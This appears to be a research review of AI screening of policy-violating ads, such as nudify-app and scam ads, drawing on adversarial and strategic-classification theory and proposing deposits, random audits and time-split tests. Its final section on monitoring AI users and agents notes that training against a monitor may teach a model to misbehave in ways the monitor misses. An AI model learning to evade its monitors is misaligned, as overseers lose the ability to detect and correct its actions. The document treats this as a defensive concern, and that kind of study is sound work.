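This figure is optimistic. Moderators or rule-based filters had already identified the violating ads, so the test left out any that got past both. The harmless ads included popular ones with few complaints, which are probably easy to recognise.

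The paper also reports that the model recognised 78.1% of harmless ads, but elsewhere gives the model's accuracy on ads without risk as 98.6%. If the lower figure is right, the model would wrongly block almost 22,000 of the 99,500 legitimate ads in the earlier threshold example.

### Ads in unfamiliar styles

AI screeners are trained on past ads but have to judge new ones. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in advertising style affect detection. They studied ads blended into the answers of AI search engines, where a product recommendation can look like part of the answer.

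The detectors were trained on a public collection of 44,727 answers from four AI search services. Language models had inserted ads into 13,996 of them. The prompts specified where each ad should go and how to phrase it, but not its advertising style.

For the new tests, the researchers had language models write new ads for the same products in four styles, which combined an overt or covert approach with an appeal to emotion or reason. An overt ad praises the product openly, while a covert one might mention it as one option among several. Newer models wrote some of the ads. The answers without ads stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the ads.

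The table gives recall for ads like those in the training data and for the hardest combination, covert ads that appealed to reason and came from newer models.

| Detector | Familiar ads | Hardest new ads |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels each word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labels each word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, judges pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, judges pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
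| Random forest, checks which words appear | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The random forest scored nearly as well as MiniLM on familiar ads but missed more than half of the new ones. Choosing a detector by its score on the original test could therefore have been a serious mistake.

Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. Emotional ads were significantly easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28, perhaps because a writer needs extra words to create a mood. Several detectors performed better on overt emotional ads than on the ads they were trained on.

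The detectors that label each word held up best, probably because they learned to mark the product, the advertiser and the rest of the ad. A writer can change an ad's tone freely but still has to mention what is for sale. The same approach could help with nudify ads, which have to direct buyers to an app or website even when the wording is bland.

These ads may have been easier to catch than a real seller's, because each one named its product and nobody rewrote the ones a detector caught. Language models also added them to finished answers, and an ad that shaped the whole answer from the start might be harder to find.

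### Scam videos judged from text, images and policy

Sellers can make one part of an ad look harmless and put the offer in another. *Beyond Metadata* (Kulsum, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 120 YouTube scam videos for signs of fraud in the text, sound and pictures. In 117 videos, the signs appeared in at least two of these, and in the other three they appeared only in the pictures. One video had a harmless-looking title and description but invited viewers to a private channel to buy a cryptocurrency trading bot.

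The researchers combined three earlier collections into a set of 3,839 videos, 949 of them scams. They trained models on 1,500 videos and tested them on the other 2,339, which included 449 scams. A model given only the title and description had an F1 of 76.6%. Adding an audio transcript raised the F1 to 78.0%, a small gain because many scam videos have only background music.

A model given video frames but no text scored 79.6%, and one given both scored 80.6%. The best model, which scored 83.0%, had also learned to justify each decision by citing criteria from YouTube's scam policy, such as impersonating a company or promising quick money.

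The best model missed 40 scams and raised 128 false alarms, compared with 74 and 155 using the title and description alone. The improvement might be larger on a platform. About three quarters of the scams in the test came from a collection that an earlier tool had compiled by reading titles and descriptions, so that collection probably contains few scams with innocent titles.

Using several kinds of evidence also made the model harder to fool. When the researchers disguised the text of 100 scam videos, the text-only model's accuracy fell by up to 33%, while the combined model's fell by 1%. Distorting the pictures lowered the combined model's accuracy by at most 3%. But the researchers changed one kind of evidence at a time, and a seller can disguise text and pictures together.

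They also ran the best model on 6,374 videos found by searching YouTube for scam-related terms. It flagged 1,864, and YouTube has since removed 316 of these. Without the removal rate for the videos the model did not flag, that is weak evidence of accuracy. A manual check of 100 results is more useful, and it found seven mistakes.

### Fixed tests and sellers who try again

All the scores above come from test sets that stay the same during testing. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHarmBench* that such sets understate how often AI moderators, including leading 2026 models, fail once people revise blocked messages.

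Repeated attempts explain part of this gap. Suppose a screener catches 90% of violating ads in a fixed test. If a seller submits ten versions of an ad and the screener judges each independently, at least one will get through 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Similarity between the versions lowers this figure, because a screener that blocked one will often block the next, but a seller who learns from each rejection raises it again. A fixed test doesn't measure either effect.

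The tests also leave out evidence available to a platform. Zheng and colleagues did not collect usernames, to protect privacy, and Kulsum and colleagues ignored view and like counts because scammers can fake them. None of the models had data on who had paid for an ad or what else the account had submitted. For an ad as bland as the tea example, the account's links to banned sellers could be stronger evidence than the wording.

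Violations were also far more common in these collections (12% of the RedNote posts and 19% of the test videos) than they probably are among all submitted ads, so precision would be lower on a platform.

A platform could run a more realistic test by replaying everything its banned advertisers submitted, in the original order, and counting how many ads a new screener lets through before it stops each advertiser. Replaying the records of honest advertisers would show how many it would stop by mistake. Even this test would miss how banned advertisers would adapt to the new screener, because they were responding to the old one.

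## What the theory of adaptive adversaries implies for AI monitors

Tests on fixed sets of ads don't measure how sellers react to a screener. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have studied such reactions as a game in which one player sets a screening rule and the other changes what it submits. Much of the later theory builds on two models, one designed for spam and one for decisions such as school admissions. Both also help predict what sellers of nudify apps will do when a platform changes its ad review.

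### Spam filters that expect a reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Each message x is a list of features, such as the words it contains. The spammer can turn x into another message x′ at a cost W(x, x′), and gains G by getting through a message that the filter would have caught. If x* is the cheapest altered version that passes, the spammer's best reply is:

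send x* if the filter would catch x and W(x, x*) < G; otherwise send x

The spammer makes the change that gets the ad past the filter with the least effort and lost sales, and only if the benefit outweighs them, so no spammer rewrites an ad so thoroughly that it no longer sells the product.

The filter can then reason backwards. For each message it receives, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one:

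P(x′ | spam, after changes) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

A message padded with just enough innocent words to pass therefore becomes suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Their simulated spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and, in the simplest version, lost one point for each word it added.

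| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adds words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The adversary-aware filter did far better, but it was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, which no platform has. It still missed a third of the spam when the spammer used synonyms. That test is the closest to bland nudify ads, because the wording changes but not the offer.

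When the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other, the game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that helped spam get through stopped working once the filter had learned from that spam. The spammer then dropped them, and they became useful again. If a platform retrains its screener only on recent ads, the screener could stop recognizing old disguises in the same way, so the platform should keep older violating ads in the training data.

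Dalvi and colleagues did not settle when such games have an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dritsoula (2017) later gave an efficient way to find every equilibrium in a game where the attacker weighs its gains against the penalty for being detected, and the defender weighs detecting attacks against raising false alarms.

### Rules that people can see and respond to

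*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do better. If it admits pupils on this basis, parents can buy an attic full of unread books.

In their model, a player called Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). A player called Contestant, whose true features are x, can present features y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is:

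f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so Contestant changes features only if some accepted y has a cost below 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision f(Δ(x)) matches the correct answer h(x), where x is a person's true features and Δ(x) is the features they present. Honest people can also respond to the rule here, whereas in the spam model only spammers change anything.

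The main result applies when each set of features has a fixed cost, and moving from x to y costs the difference between the two, or nothing if y costs less than x. Jury can then do as well as possible by accepting everyone whose features cost at least some amount t, because anyone who can bear the cost of moving to the lowest-cost accepted set of features will get in, whatever else the rule accepts.

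Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical seller's account history would cost $100 to build, an honest advertiser's would cost $400, and approval is worth $150 to the seller. If the monitor requires a history that would cost $150 to build, it rejects the seller's current account, but the seller can pay the missing $50 and pass. If it requires $250, the missing amount equals the value of approval, so the seller has no reason to pay it. The honest advertiser passes without doing anything.

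Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily add words but would find it hard to gain followers, and would be reluctant to remove a link or phone number because spam without one loses much of its purpose. When simulated spammers adapted even a little, the method beat a standard classifier, although the researchers had deliberately given it inaccurate estimates of how much each change would burden a spammer.

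Even approximating the best rule is provably intractable when the costs of adapting to it can take any form. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding rules that are only better than their close neighbours, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that a type of rule learnable from examples may become unlearnable once people respond to it, even if the costs are very simple. These are worst-case results, but they suggest that a platform can't rely on a more powerful model alone and also has to find out what each change costs the seller.

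### What a ban costs the seller

The same reasoning applies to whole accounts. A seller replaces a banned account if the next one will probably make money:

profit per account = margin per hour × hours before removal − replacement cost

Suppose a seller earns $10 an hour after paying for ads, and a new account costs $30. These numbers are invented, though Horwitz paid at most $30 to set up a test account. The seller breaks even on each account after 3 hours. The table assumes that the seller uses one account at a time and replaces it immediately.

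| Hours before removal | Replacement cost | Profit per account | Accounts in 30 days | Profit in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $30 | $210 | 30 | $6,300 |
| 6 | $30 | $30 | 120 | $3,600 |
| 3 | $30 | $0 | 240 | $0 |
| 24 | $300 | −$60 | 30 | −$1,800 |

Cutting the time to removal from 24 hours to 6 reduces profit per account by 86%, but monthly profit by only 43%, because the seller uses four times as many accounts. The platform would report four times as many bans while the seller still made $3,600 a month. Raising the replacement cost to $300 would make the business unprofitable even if removal still took 24 hours.

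The average time to removal matters more than the median. If a platform removes nine accounts in ten after one hour but leaves the tenth up for 60 hours, the average is 6.9 hours. The seller loses $20 on a typical account but makes an average of $39 per account. A platform that publishes only its median removal time could look very effective while the seller stays in business.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a similar condition for decision-makers who can check claims as well as score them. Faking stops paying when:

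p × Δ ≥ D

Here p is the chance of detection, Δ is the difference between the value of acceptance and the value of being caught, and D is the advantage of faking over the best alternative. In their example, Δ is 2, and an applicant can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by inflating reported assets, which costs 0.2. At a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

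A nudify seller has no honest way to get approval, so D is the entire profit. In the 24-hour row with the $30 account, approval brings in $240, which leaves a D of $210 after the price of the account. If the platform catches an ad before it runs and only closes the account, Δ is $240, and the platform must catch 87.5% of the ads to deter the seller. If the seller also loses a $180 deposit, Δ is $420, and catching half of the ads is enough.

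Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume a limit on the penalty, and that limit is low for a seller with disposable accounts. They show that a firm may do best by tolerating some cheating, because the people with the least to lose are the hardest to deter. But the firm in their model considers only its own accuracy and inspection costs. Including harm to the people in the fake images would justify more checking.

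### Signals that sellers can't change cheaply

Both founding models imply that a screener should give little weight to features a seller can change for almost nothing, such as wording, images and page names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) turns this into a condition on the weights in a score:

Cw ≤ c

Table C records how much each gaming action raises each signal, w lists the signals' weights, and c lists the actions' costs. The condition holds if no action raises the score by more than it costs. For example, if a batch of fake followers raises the follower signal by 10 points and costs the equivalent of 2 points, the weight on followers can be at most 0.2. The cost of creating identities is part of c, so a platform that raises this cost can put more weight on its other signals.

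In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026), who work on trust and safety at the ride-hailing company Grab, argue that fake accounts and scripts get cheaper with scale, but the merchant accounts and bank cards that receive the money don't, because each needs its own identity check or recruit. A fraud ring therefore can't combine large scale, low costs and widely spread payouts. He and Loh expect it to receive its money through fewer accounts.

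Their method counts how many of each merchant's customers show a weak warning sign and flags merchants with far more than expected. Suppose 5% of ordinary customers show the sign. A merchant with 100 customers should have about 5 of them, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 27 would be ten standard deviations above the expected number. In a replay of a real case of promotion fraud, the sign alone had a precision of 16%. With a cutoff of ten standard deviations, precision rose above 91% and recall above 99%. The sign appeared on 99.8% of the known fraudsters in that case, but on only 55.9% in a credit card case, where the method couldn't catch the others.

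An advertising platform doesn't see a nudify app's payouts, but many ads lead to the same few apps or share a payer, as in the network that the Tech Transparency Project traced. A platform could add up weak signs for each app or payer, such as a days-old page or a nonsense payer name. The researchers He and Loh expect their method to work less well where cryptocurrency makes it easy to spread payouts, and some nudify sites accept cryptocurrency.

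*Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) shows that people can sometimes pass checks one at a time that they couldn't pass all at once, because they can adjust between checks. A seller does much the same by showing a harmless page during review and changing it after approval. A recheck should therefore cover the ad, its landing page and the account at the same time.

### What a rejection gives away

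Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and showed how an outsider can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to defeat them. A seller can learn about an ad monitor in a similar way, from its decision on each submitted ad. A platform can slow this learning by telling the seller which rule the ad broke, but not its score or the detail that triggered the rejection. It can also limit resubmissions across all accounts that share a payer or destination.

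Secrecy can backfire, however. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, and assuming that a perfect rule exists, the decision-maker makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with an open rule, where γ measures how long people remember old rules. That is ten times as many when γ = 0.9. People who misjudge the rule still change their features, which leaves the decision-maker with misleading data.

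In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), Hikri and Rosenfeld consider a compromise in which the decision-maker publishes several possible rules and uses one of them. The users in their model are cautious and make a change only if it would satisfy every possible rule, so some give up on gaming. A moderate amount of ambiguity gives the most accurate results. But a seller with many $30 accounts has little reason to be cautious and can submit the ad to see whether it passes. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a "price of opacity", the change in error from hiding a rule, which can be positive or negative.

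Hiding a monitor's details probably helps most with signals that are easy to change, such as particular words. He and Loh argue that a platform can publish their whole method, because sellers could avoid it only by paying for many more payout points.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

Platforms should test a screener on ads submitted after its training data ends. If a platform trains on ads from January to June and tests on ads from July to September, the score will reflect some of the sellers' adaptation. A random split would put near-copies of the same ads in both the training and test sets, and the score would be too high.

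*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies a method that attaches a guaranteed error rate to predictions, and estimates how much more data the method needs when people respond to the prediction rule. It needs 1/(1 − L)² times as much, where L measures how strongly the data shift when the rule changes. That is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and about 11 times at L = 0.7. L is larger when people can change their behavior easily, and the guarantee requires L to be below 1. The exact multiples may not apply to ad review, but they are a reason to expect screening to be harder where new accounts and ads cost little.

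Later data also need reliable labels. He and Loh note that fraud labels can arrive months late and are often incomplete. In their credit card case, precision appeared to be 17% based on police labels, but at least 87% after a manual check of flagged users who had no label.

To estimate misses, a platform can have people check a random sample of approved ads. Suppose they check 10,000 and find 12 violations. The estimated rate is 0.12% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.06% to 0.21%). If the platform approved 5 million ads that month, about 6,000 violating ads got through (range about 3,100 to 10,500). If it also blocked 50,000 violating ads, it caught about 89% of all violating ads (range 83% to 94%).

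Sellers can't learn to avoid being selected for review, because selection doesn't depend on anything in the ad. They can still fool the reviewer with cloaking or paywalls. If reviewers therefore recognise only two thirds of the violations they open, the 12 they found in a sample of 10,000 ads imply 18, and the true rate is 0.18%.

The interval also shows that a small change means little. If the next month's sample contains 6 violations instead of 12, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Even if a sample contained no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 1,500 of the 5 million ads. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. A platform could instead check more ads from new accounts and correct for the oversampling in the calculation.

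### What honest advertisers lose

Vague rejections hurt honest advertisers, who need to know what to fix. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that adding possible rules to the published set never makes it easier for qualified people to make sure they pass. A platform could give more detail to verified advertisers with long records, since they would lose a lot if banned. It could also let anyone appeal to a person who tests the product. A reply such as "we tried the app and it made a nude image" would help an honest developer without giving a dishonest one any new information. New businesses would still get less help than established ones.

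Identity checks take time and money, which matters most to small businesses. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyses online communities where anyone can take a new name for free. Members who cheat can return as newcomers, so the community has to treat all newcomers with suspicion. The paper proves that no stable arrangement in a large community produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment for a while. An entry fee removes the need for suspicion, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats excludes poor newcomers.

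A refundable deposit is easier on honest advertisers. In the seller example, a $270 deposit on top of the $30 account creates the $300 replacement cost. An honest business that gets its deposit back after 90 days loses about $7 in interest at 10% a year. If the platform wrongly banned 2% of honest businesses and kept their deposits, the average honest business would lose about another $5. Some businesses may not have $270 to spare, so the platform could instead limit their ad spending at first. If the limit cut the seller's margin to $1 an hour, the seller would need 30 hours instead of 3 to break even on a $30 account.

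*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a system with levels of increasing difficulty and reward, in which people can move up or down. Under suitable rules, honest effort is the best long-term strategy even though gaming the system is easier at any given moment. This requires people to keep the same identity, because someone who can start again under a new name has less to lose from moving down.

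Verification can also expose people's identities. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests relying on existing login services, since honest users often already have credentials while an attacker needs more for each extra account. But people may behave differently without anonymity. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary issue one anonymous identifier per person. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary confirm that a person hasn't had an identifier before without learning which one they receive. A platform could then ban the identifier without knowing whose it is. This wouldn't stop sellers from renting other people's identities, and Dekker found some advertisers offering to rent verified accounts.

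Lower thresholds also block ads for lawful apps, such as ordinary photo editors. In the earlier invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 flagged another 2,040 ads, of which 150 broke the rules. Instead of blocking those ads, the platform could test the apps, which would only delay honest advertisers. At an invented cost of $5 per test, it would spend $10,200, or $68 per extra violation found.

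Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that checks like these let a decision-maker use an informative signal that people could otherwise fake, instead of discarding it. But checks sometimes accuse honest people, and in their model, checking more than needed to deter cheating makes everyone worse off overall. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and milder penalties. This is an argument against letting platforms set large deposits without outside limits.

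### Monitors for AI users and AI agents

AI companies also use monitors to detect customers who misuse their models and to watch AI agents, which are models that do tasks such as writing and running software. Like advertisers, customers can open new accounts and learn from refusals. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that tracking users over time works better if identity or payment checks make new accounts harder to get. The lessons about costly signals, later data and random checks also apply to customers, although reading a random sample of private conversations is more intrusive than opening public ads.

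Time to detection needs to be measured differently for AI monitors than for ad screening. An ad does more harm the longer it runs, but a single answer from an AI tool could give a customer everything needed for a crime, and banning the account an hour later wouldn't undo that.

The account calculation doesn't apply to an agent that its developer runs. The agent doesn't pay for accounts and can't return under a new name after a ban unless the developer starts it again. The developer can also read its whole record and put the same model in the same situation many times, which no platform can do with a seller. A flaw in one copy is probably present in the others, so stopping one copy does little, while fixing or withdrawing the model deals with the flaw in all of them.

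Limits on feedback still matter for agents. If a developer trains a model until it no longer triggers the monitor, the training may remove the bad behaviour or teach the model to do it in ways the monitor misses. The developer can guard against the second outcome by testing with a monitor that played no part in the training.

Random checks work for agents too, but they are weak evidence about rare, severe actions. If a random sample of 10,000 actions contains no violations, the true violation rate could still be about 0.03%, or 3,000 violations a day for an agent that takes 10 million actions a day. A platform might tolerate that many bad ads while it improves its screening, but a developer whose agent can delete a company's records would need to check deletions before the agent carries them out.
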